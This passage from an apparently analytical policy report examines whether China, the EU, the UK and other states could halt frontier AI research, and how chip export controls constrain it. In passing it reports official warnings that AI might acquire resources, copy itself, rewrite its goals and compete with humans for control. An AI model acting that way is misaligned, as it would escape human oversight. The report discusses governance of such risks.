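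The government went further with private tutoring, banning companies in July 2021 from making a profit by teaching school subjects outside school. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed about 60,000 people. Many parents still wanted lessons, so tutors continued to teach in private homes, often for higher fees. As with Bitcoin mining, the large operators obeyed, while much of the small-scale activity continued in secret.

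This record makes it likely that the government could shut down most large training runs on Chinese territory within weeks. Perhaps a dozen companies matter, and it already knows who they are and where their data centres are. But the leaders had decided they could do without tutoring and mining, whereas they have spent years promoting AI and have never tried to close an industry they had promoted in this way. The Didi case also suggests that a halt might not last. The CAC imposed the restrictions without a vote and lifted them the same way, after the economy had slowed and the leadership wanted private companies to invest again. Foreign governments would remember this if China announced a halt to AI research.

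### Where the state's reach is weaker

Local governments compete for AI companies by offering cheap electricity, subsidised computing and investment. Their officials are judged partly on economic growth, so they have reason to protect a local laboratory. In July 2025 Xi complained that the provinces all proposed the same projects, in AI, computing power and electric cars, and asked whether every province had to develop those industries. Some provinces that duplicate projects when the central government wants restraint may also be slow to close them. They could do little to protect the largest sites, which belong to national companies and draw their power from state grids, but a medium-sized data centre owned by a city government would be easier to overlook.

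Chinese developers have released the weights of many of their best models, and no government can recall copies already downloaded. Beijing encourages such releases. *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) describes an action plan that promotes open-source development and better access to computing power. In September 2026 Xi offered to set up an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Officials could still stop Chinese companies from releasing new weights, since the companies are easy to identify.

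Limits are also harder to enforce when Chinese companies use computing abroad. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asia. The Chinese government can give orders to the companies' managers in Beijing or Hangzhou, but it can't send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's permission. It would have to rely on the companies' records and on informants. Most Chinese companies would probably obey because their staff, customers and assets are largely in China, but a small team with foreign investors would have less to lose by disobeying.

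American policy may unintentionally make Chinese AI research easier for Beijing to control. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* says the rules target a large grey market in which Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in third countries. If the rules work, these companies will have to do more of their training in China, where their government can find it.

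The CAC does not control military research. China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, and the Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to that commission. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. Xi could order civilian and military research to stop at the same time, but civilian regulators could not check that the armed forces had complied, and foreign governments would have even less information. Companies and universities also work for the military, so an exemption for defence could allow some of the same researchers to continue working on similar models.

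A narrower order would be harder to enforce than a ban on all large training runs. Gao Wen, who directs a large laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, argued at a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026 that restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, replied in effect that companies may not know in advance when a model will do either.

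### What Beijing has said about slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace frontier AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. A reporter asked for China's view at the Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should promote "open and inclusive development" of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder its governance. He did not say whether China would slow down.

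Guo gave a longer answer the next day, recorded in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*. He said AI was developing so fast that it was more important than ever to adjust its regulation and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He also said that China gave equal weight to development and security. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Neither answer commits China to a slowdown or rules out one that many countries agreed on.

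The fullest official text from that week is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the CAC's guidance with help from research institutes and companies. The preface states that AI has begun to improve itself in a self-reinforcing way, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this change will exceed human foresight and control. The framework also includes safety guidelines for model research and development, which the 2023 measures regulate only for companies that serve the public. The guidelines are recommendations, however, and the framework's opening principles put promoting innovation first.

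Chinese officials expressed concern about losing control of AI before the American appeals. The first version of the framework, in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' version of *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The second version, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and repeated this to Trump when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Each edition of the framework has been more specific about the danger, but none proposes stopping a class of research because of it.

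State newspapers were blunter than the diplomats. China Daily called the American executives' appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times compared Anthropic's proposals to a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA. Amodei had given them some grounds for suspicion, because he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, partly through strict controls on chip exports. A Chinese official could therefore reject his proposal without objecting to a halt that bound both countries equally.

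At the forum in Hong Kong, Gao said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single concern. Gong Ke, who runs a state-backed institute for AI strategy, thought the pace should depend on evidence and market forces, but he also wanted to require developers to report accidents. The government listens to such advisers, but their remarks are not government policy.

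The leadership's plans for AI give it another reason to continue research. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. AI is also part of China's diplomacy. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*. Existing models could serve many of these goals, so a halt to frontier research would not necessarily prevent China from meeting them. But a halt would be awkward for a government that presents itself as the developing world's supplier of AI.

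### How outsiders read these statements

Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but differ in how they describe and rank them. On this view, Chinese officials see AI as dangerous but manageable through standards, testing and supervision. If those methods clearly failed, officials might go further.

Others give more weight to competition. A Bloomberg report, summarised in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, notes that senior executives in Chinese AI have generally not asked for a slowdown, and that the government treats AI as a means to economic growth and national power. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, in *Китай отговори*, argues that Beijing regulates AI strictly at home but is unwilling to accept outside limits on development. The record of the past few years fits this view well. Almost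 all the interventions described above protected social order, Chinese chipmakers or Chinese technology, and none aimed to reduce the risk of losing control of a frontier model.

Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. If that is right, China could still order and enforce a halt at home, but other governments would have trouble believing it. The institute judges enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries at present, which leaves open whether China's position could change. China has accepted intrusive inspections before, including at its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and some data centre checks do not require inspectors to see the weights.

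A threat to the Party itself may be the danger most likely to change the leadership's mind. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks of AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that one of them was a threat to the security of China's political regime. Chen asked for stronger AI security and did not propose a halt. But his ministry has far more power to investigate companies than the CAC does, and the Party has seldom put commercial interests first when it believed its rule was at stake.

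## The European Union, the United Kingdom and states with smaller research bases

Outside the United States and China, governments have much less frontier research to halt. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5 per cent. It projects that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold about 11 per cent by the end of the decade. Some of these governments could still ban AI research at home more easily than an American president could, because they face weaker courts or fewer powerful companies.

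### The European Union's powers over models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Developers have extra duties if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOPs. Training on 10,000 H100 chips could pass that threshold in about a month. The European Commission, the Union's executive, supervises these developers through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

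The AI Office normally starts by asking for documents. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request the source code and access through an API, the connection other software uses to reach a model. Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

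The Commission can do more than ask, because a developer that refuses risks a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A company with sales of €50 billion would therefore pay up to €1.5 billion, which it might prefer to losing its European customers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and included questions about training data, security, outside evaluations and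 the monitoring of released models.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the responsible unit in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the Commission's figures of more than 140 staff in the whole Office and over 40 in its safety unit. This staff may be enough to question the few companies that build frontier models, but not to inspect data centres in 27 countries, so a halt would depend on national police and regulators.

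### The exemption for research

The EU's AI Act regulates products, and Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The only exception is testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) also exempts models that developers build and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. The Act's preamble, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the Act should respect freedom of science and extends the exemption to research aimed at a product.

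A company in Paris can train a model of any size without the European Commission's permission. China's 2023 measures on generative AI leave almost the same gap.

The exemption is incomplete. Companies that sell a high-risk model in Europe have to manage its risks throughout its life, including during development. Most major developers have also accepted a voluntary code of practice, in which they promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, though they largely judge this themselves. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes a power to evaluate models before release, but Article 2(8) makes that doubtful for a model that its developer has not yet offered to anyone in Europe.

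It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, for example to help design the next one (Pistillo, 2025). The Act covers systems supplied "for own use in the Union", which seems to include internal use, but the company could reply that it uses the system only for scientific research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo proposes a compromise in which the Act would not apply while a company was still building and testing a system, but would apply once staff started using it, unless research was its sole purpose. Even on this reading, the Commission could not forbid the training itself.

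### Who in Europe could forbid research

No European authority has a general power to forbid AI research, so a halt would need a new law. The Union could probably pass one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. This power has limits, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because it did too little to improve that market. But the Union has already used Article 114 to restrict research. A 2010 directive bans experiments on great apes except in rare emergencies, and a 2014 regulation, which rests partly on the same article, forbids clinical trials that alter the genes a patient could pass on. The Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research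 but permits proportionate limits.

The Commission would have to propose the ban, which would then need a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the population. The original AI Act took three years, but the 2026 amendments, which included a ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, took about eight months. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), since 2 December nobody may sell or use such a system in the Union, and a company that does can be fined 7 per cent of its turnover. The Union can therefore outlaw a class of AI product within a year if its members agree. A European halt would be fairly credible because repealing it would be as slow as passing it.

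A member state could also act alone. Creating human embryos for research has been a crime in Germany since 1990, even though the constitution protects scientific freedom. A national ban on AI research might conflict with the AI Act, which, according to its preamble, prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless the Act allows it. The state could respond that Article 2(8) excludes unreleased models from the Act altogether. This is the stronger argument, but a company would surely test it in court. The Act also leaves national security to the member states, so a Union ban might not cover military laboratories, in which case each government would have to close its own.

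Data protection law comes closest to giving European regulators power over AI training. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), national regulators can ban the processing of personal data, and the AI Act's exemption for research does not remove this power. In June 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator objected. That August, X agreed in an Irish court to stop using such posts to train its model Grok. Both companies could still train on other data, and Meta began using the posts a year later.

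### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice used the GDPR against a leading chatbot.

On 30 March 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, signed an urgent order restricting OpenAI's processing of Italians' personal data. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists among the grounds inaccurate information about people and the lack of any age check, although the service was meant for users over 13. The Garante also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. The Garante's full board ratified the order only on 8 April, according to the *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

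Three days after the ratification, the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of demands by 30 April (Garante, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check, and the service returned on 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while more Italians used tools that disguise their location.

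The second order was against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, which were less cooperative than OpenAI. In January 2025 the Garante asked them how they used Italians' data. They replied on 30 January that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The regulator issued its order the same day and opened an investigation, according to the Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This time the restriction was definitive from the start, as D'Ottavio notes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. It was based on the same article of the GDPR that the Garante had used against OpenAI, according to Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*. The regulator also asked the government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*, since it could not count on the companies to do so.

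Both orders were as fast as the American directive against Anthropic, and neither needed a new law. But they affected only people in Italy. OpenAI continued its research in San Francisco, and DeepSeek in Hangzhou. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order against it, so Italians could still run the model on their own computers or through another company.

### The United Kingdom

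Britain has no law on frontier AI. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models but, according to Chatham House, has concentrated on attracting American investment. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot demand access. Because Britain has left the Union, the AI Act does not apply there, though British companies have to follow it when they sell in the Union.

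The UK government's existing powers are poorly suited to halting AI research. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the purchase of an AI company, but not stop the company's research. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. In an emergency that threatens serious harm, it lets ministers make regulations that prohibit specified activities, which could include training runs. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days, so ministers would have to make them again at least a dozen times a year to sustain a halt. The government did not use these powers even during the coronavirus pandemic.

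Parliament, however, can forbid almost anything. British courts cannot strike down a statute, and one they declare incompatible with human rights remains in force. In November 2001 a judge ruled that existing law did not cover cloned human embryos. Nineteen days later, Parliament made it a crime to place one in a woman. A government with a majority in the House of Commons could ban large training runs almost as quickly, so Britain's legal authority is potentially greater than that of the United States. A later Parliament could repeal the ban just as easily, which would make the ban less credible.

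Britain also has experience of supervising research. Since 1991 a public authority has licensed and inspected laboratories that work on human embryos, and scientists who keep an embryo alive for more than 14 days commit a crime. The system has worked well, but it covers only embryos in British laboratories, and AI researchers can use chips in other countries.

### Google DeepMind's staff in London

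The location of the chips matters most for Google DeepMind, Britain's most important AI laboratory, which Google bought in 2014. British law applies to everyone who works in Britain, whoever employs them. But a ban on large training runs on chips in Britain would hardly affect DeepMind, because its researchers in London can use chips in another country. To restrict this work, Parliament would have to forbid people in Britain to design or direct large runs, wherever the chips are.

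Google would probably obey a British order to halt research, because officials could easily find its office and prosecute its managers, and it has a large advertising business in Britain to protect. But it could offer its researchers jobs in California, Zurich or Paris, and competitors would try to hire the rest. Google would lose some months of work and the employees who refused to leave Britain. It would still have the model weights, data and code on its servers abroad.

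Ministers could also use export controls, which cover technology that a company sends abroad electronically. If they added advanced training methods to the control list, DeepMind would need a licence to share new work with Google, its parent company. Google could challenge the order in court, because the Export Control Act 2002 protects ordinary scientific communication unless a restriction is necessary. Research in London could continue under the order, but it would be much less useful to Google. The government cannot undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because its power to review purchases covers only those made since November 2020.

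### South Korea, Japan, Canada, India, Israel, the Gulf states and Russia

The table compares these states. Most of its figures for planned data centres come from Europe 2031's list of announced projects, many of which may never be built.

| State | Legal authority | Administrative reach | Research base |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI law in force since January 2026, with small fines; a halt needs a new statute | Strong, since a few large companies do most of the work | Third by notable models; 4 gigawatts planned |
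| Japan | AI law of 2025 without penalties | Companies usually follow official requests | Skilled researchers, few large clusters |
| Canada | No AI statute; Parliament can make research a crime | Good, but staff can easily move to the United States | Strong universities; 3.6 gigawatts planned |
| India | No AI statute; wide powers to block apps and websites | Strong over large companies, weak over small ones | Many engineers; 5 gigawatts planned |
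| Israel | No AI statute; emergency regulations can override laws for three months | Strong, with close ties between the army and industry | Thousands of chip engineers, many at Nvidia |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Rulers can act by decree | Strong over sites, though American companies will use many of them | Small laboratories; 8.5 gigawatts planned |
| Russia | The president can act by decree | Strong security services, but many researchers have left | Sber and Yandex; sanctions limit the supply of chips |

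Past episodes are a better guide to these powers than the statutes. In 2020 Japan could only ask most businesses to close during the pandemic, and most complied. A request to its few large AI developers might work equally well, at least until one of them saw a competitor ignore it. India tried something closer to a licence in March 2024, when its technology ministry told companies to obtain permission before offering insufficiently tested AI models to the public. The industry complained, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. India clearly could put pressure on these companies, but it is less clear whether it lacked the legal authority to continue or changed its mind.

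Emergency powers are riskier for democratic leaders. Canada's government used its Emergencies Act against protesting lorry drivers in 2022, and a federal court later ruled this unlawful. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, legislators voted it down within hours, and he later lost office. A leader of either country who halted AI research by decree would risk defeat in the courts or the legislature, though both legislatures could pass a ban.

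The rulers of the Emirates could cut the power to the AI campus in Abu Dhabi in an afternoon, but much of the research they stopped would be American. Washington could respond by withholding the American chips that Emirati developers depend on. Decrees have also had limits in Russia, where about 100,000 information technology specialists left in 2022, by the government's own count, although the state had strong reasons to keep them.

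### What indices of government effectiveness measure

The World Bank publishes the best-known index of how well governments work. Its measure of government effectiveness combines surveys of households, companies and experts about the quality of public services and policies, the government's commitment to those policies, and the civil service's independence from political pressure. Singapore, Switzerland and Denmark have long scored higher on this measure than the United States and China.

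The index is somewhat relevant to a halt, since a competent civil service can train inspectors and a government that keeps its commitments is more credible. But it records general perceptions, so a country can score well because its schools are good and its permits arrive on time, even if no official has ever visited a data centre. The index also does not measure whether the constitution allows a ban or whether there is any frontier research to stop; Denmark, for example, scores high but has no power over a laboratory in California.

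The political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman have a measure that is closer to Mann's idea of infrastructural power. It combines 21 indicators of a state's ability to raise taxes, keep order and run an administration. But it averages a government's power over the whole of society, and a halt depends on its power over a handful of companies. Nobody publishes an index of what would matter for AI, such as inspectors who understand training runs, records of who owns the chips, and court rulings on orders against technology companies.

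### A middle-sized democracy bans frontier research

A hypothetical democracy of 40 million people has 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, one ambitious AI company, a branch of an American laboratory and several good universities. Its parliament bans anyone in the country from training a model using more than 10^25 FLOPs, or directing such a run abroad, and the police enforce the law well.

The domestic company cancels its next large model, and a publicly funded supercomputer stops its biggest runs. Universities continue almost all their work, because few could afford a run of that size. Research on better algorithms also continues unless parliament bans it separately, and foreign developers can use whatever the universities publish.

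The American laboratory moves its branch within a few months. The domestic company's founders may follow with their investors and best engineers, leaving an office to adapt foreign models for local customers. Chips already in the country keep running finished models. Europe 2031 observes that manufacturers already produce close to their maximum and will sell future chips to buyers elsewhere.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect on the world. Suppose that frontier progress depends only on total compute, which grows by a factor *g* each year, and that the ban permanently removes a share *f* of it. The delay in years is

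*d* = ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln *g*

Europe 2031 estimates that AI compute is growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, if the whole 1 per cent of world compute disappeared, the world would reach any given level of compute less than five days later. If half of it moved abroad, the delay would be just over two days. If all of Europe, which has 5 per cent, imposed a ban and none of its compute moved abroad, the delay would be about 24 days.

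These figures probably overstate a country's control over compute, because chips can move, and may understate its control over ideas. In 2017, eight researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A country that is home to a few such people could slow progress by more than its share of chips suggests, but only if they stopped working instead of emigrating. By the measure of Brinks and colleagues, the law would be strong at home because it would change what companies do there, though it would change very little elsewhere.

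### Markets, example and votes

Supporters of action by smaller states can answer that this calculation counts only research on those states' territory. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also have influence through the chip supply chain. Other states can influence foreign developers through their markets, their example and international negotiations.

The market argument is strongest for the European Union, which has about 450 million consumers. Developers prefer to build one model for every country, so a European condition of sale can affect training in California, as with the promise about continuing development in the code of practice. But a developer can withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. Chatham House says the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy European rules, has not yet appeared in AI, and that many possible imitators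 have turned away from strict regulation. Market access also gives governments more influence over products than over research that a company keeps to itself.

Italy's restrictions on AI products have had some influence on other governments. After its order against ChatGPT, European data protection authorities set up a joint task force on the service. South Korea suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app about two weeks after Italy's order against it. In both cases, other governments followed a measure that targeted a foreign product and required little sacrifice from them. They would be less willing to follow one that closed their own laboratories.

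Smaller states may have more influence over the wording of an agreement. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that middle powers cannot enforce a pause but can convene talks and draft rules that rivals would not propose to each other. It recommends rules that benefit a state whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal weapons. By that reasoning, a halt to frontier research would not qualify, because a state that stops alone gives up an advantage.

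The treaty against anti-personnel landmines is a partly encouraging precedent for smaller states. Canada led the negotiations, and 122 states signed in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but the legal trade in these mines almost ended. In 2025 and 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

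## Which states control the supply of AI chips

A government can constrain AI research outside its borders by withholding something the research needs. AI chips are the best candidate because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and a Taiwanese company makes them with Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory. The finished chips may then go to a data centre in Malaysia. The government at each step could refuse a licence or permit.

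### From the designer to the data centre

The table shows which government could block each step, and roughly how long that would take to reduce the supply of new computing power. Chips that customers already own would keep working in the meantime and for years afterwards.

| Step | Government | Main law | Time until a refusal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and sale | United States | Export Control Reform Act | Days |
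| Lithography machines | Netherlands | EU dual-use regulation and a Dutch order of 2023 | Years for new machines, months if repairs stop |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Weeks to months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Months, once stocks run out |
| Materials and tools | Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Months for chemicals, years for machines |
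| Installation | Host country | Trade, planning and electricity laws | Hours, if the government cuts the power |

The United States can act quickly because Nvidia, AMD and Google, which all design AI chips, are American companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can stop a sale by sending the company a letter, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022.

A lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of a circuit on a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which factories need to print the finest circuits at a reasonable cost. The Dutch government has never licensed one for China, and since September 2023 it has also required licences for some older models. Factories can keep using the machines they already have, so refusing to sell new ones mainly affects factories that would have opened two or three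 years later. Refusing spare parts and repairs would disrupt chip production sooner. Germany could also interrupt production of the machines, because the German company Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors.

Taiwan has the most immediate power over the world's supply of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading ones, including those of Nvidia, AMD and Google. A chip spends about three months in the factory and customers keep few in reserve, so if Taiwan refused to export chips, it would soon affect every country building data centres. TSMC's factory in Arizona began producing Nvidia chips in 2025, but it could not replace the factories in Taiwan for years. In June 2025 Taiwan used its law against China by adding Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, to its list of restricted buyers.

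High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

Japan supplies much of the chipmaking equipment and most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Photoresist spoils within months, so buyers can't stockpile much of it. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its licensing of photoresist and two other chip materials for South Korea. South Korean factories kept running because Japan continued to approve many shipments, the factories found other suppliers, and the South Korean government paid companies to make the materials at home. Japan ended the restrictions in 2023. A complete refusal would have done more damage, but even these mild restrictions led a friendly country to depend less on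 Japan.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

The United States can also control chips that never enter its territory. Under its foreign direct product rules, American export law covers a product made abroad if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment comes directly from such technology or software. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American machines, so these rules can cover almost any advanced AI chip. Under a separate test, a foreign product can be covered because it contains American parts. A small share of American parts, known as the *de minimis* level, is usually exempt, but for some goods a single American part is enough.

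Huawei was the first large target. In May 2020 the United States extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries to the company in September. The United States could enforce the rules without sending officials into Taiwanese factories because TSMC could not risk losing its American machines, software and customers.

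In October 2022 the bureau applied the same method to advanced chips and supercomputers for all of China. The new rules also restricted what Americans anywhere could do for Chinese chipmakers, even when no American goods were involved, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). A year later the bureau extended licensing to 43 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because Chinese companies were obtaining restricted goods through third countries. It also put 13 Chinese chip companies on its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that any factory in the world now needs an American licence to supply them.

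In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to memory and added two more foreign direct product rules. The aim was to delay China's advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. By then, investigators had found a TSMC component inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after TSMC was supposed to have stopped supplying Huawei. In January 2025, the bureau told foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, how to check their customers more carefully (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025).

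### How far allies decide for themselves

American pressure has influenced Dutch export controls but has not fully determined them. The Netherlands stopped ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China in 2019 after American lobbying, and the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 followed months of negotiation with American officials. But the Dutch and Japanese governments chose which machines to cover. When the United States revised its own list later that year, it apparently wanted to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

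American law may apply to an ally's companies even if the ally declines to act. In late 2023 the United States restricted two older ASML machines that the Dutch rules had left out. The Netherlands added them to its own list a year later, and so regained the right to decide on those licences. The American rules of December 2024 then exempted equipment from countries with similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to bring equipment into their factories in China.

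In principle, these allies could also use their position against the United States. If Taiwan refused to export AI chips, American companies would have almost no new ones within months. Taiwan has the legal authority to do this and could enforce it, because the factories are on its soil. But it relies on American weapons and probably on American forces to deter a Chinese invasion, and TSMC relies on American equipment. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are also American military allies. All four are very unlikely to halt American AI research this way unless their own survival seems to depend on it.

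### What the controls have done to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 in violation of American controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other starts with the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. The medians are similar, at 530,000 and 700,000, but both calculations depend on guesses about things nobody has observed. Epoch assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, but accepts that the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

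Smuggling also responds to the controls. In April 2025 the United States began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China over roughly the next three months. Selling these chips is legal in China, so the police there have no reason to help enforce the US controls.

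The controls have nevertheless restricted China's supply. In November 2023 Nvidia disclosed that China and other restricted destinations had usually provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute excluding smuggled chips, and perhaps 8 or 9 per cent including them. Shares of revenue and compute are not directly comparable, and American companies would have expanded faster than Chinese ones in any case, but the controls probably account for much of the difference.

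Washington has since relaxed some of its export controls. President Trump cleared the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, for sale to China in December 2025. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). By the end of May it had approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). It approved 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)).

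Few of these chips seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". A Commerce Department official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped them. An H200 has the same maximum speed as an H100, so the approved chips would have added at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, a third more than the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. A change in US policy can therefore affect China's chip supply more than smuggling does.

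Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which the smuggling estimate leaves out. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, estimated in October 2026 that computing power rented abroad would make up about 24 per cent of China's total computing power by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027, according to the Brazilian news site iG. About three-quarters of the foreign data centres were in Southeast Asia. The institute stressed that rented computing is hard to measure because cloud companies rarely name their customers.

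Renting grew because American rules seemed to let Chinese companies pay to use the best chips in other countries, even though they could not buy them. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the bureau could have prevented this through conditions on export licences but historically did not, probably because officials saw no imminent threat. Chinese companies also had a reason to avoid data centres in the United States, where the government can more easily gather intelligence on them.

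### Huawei's production

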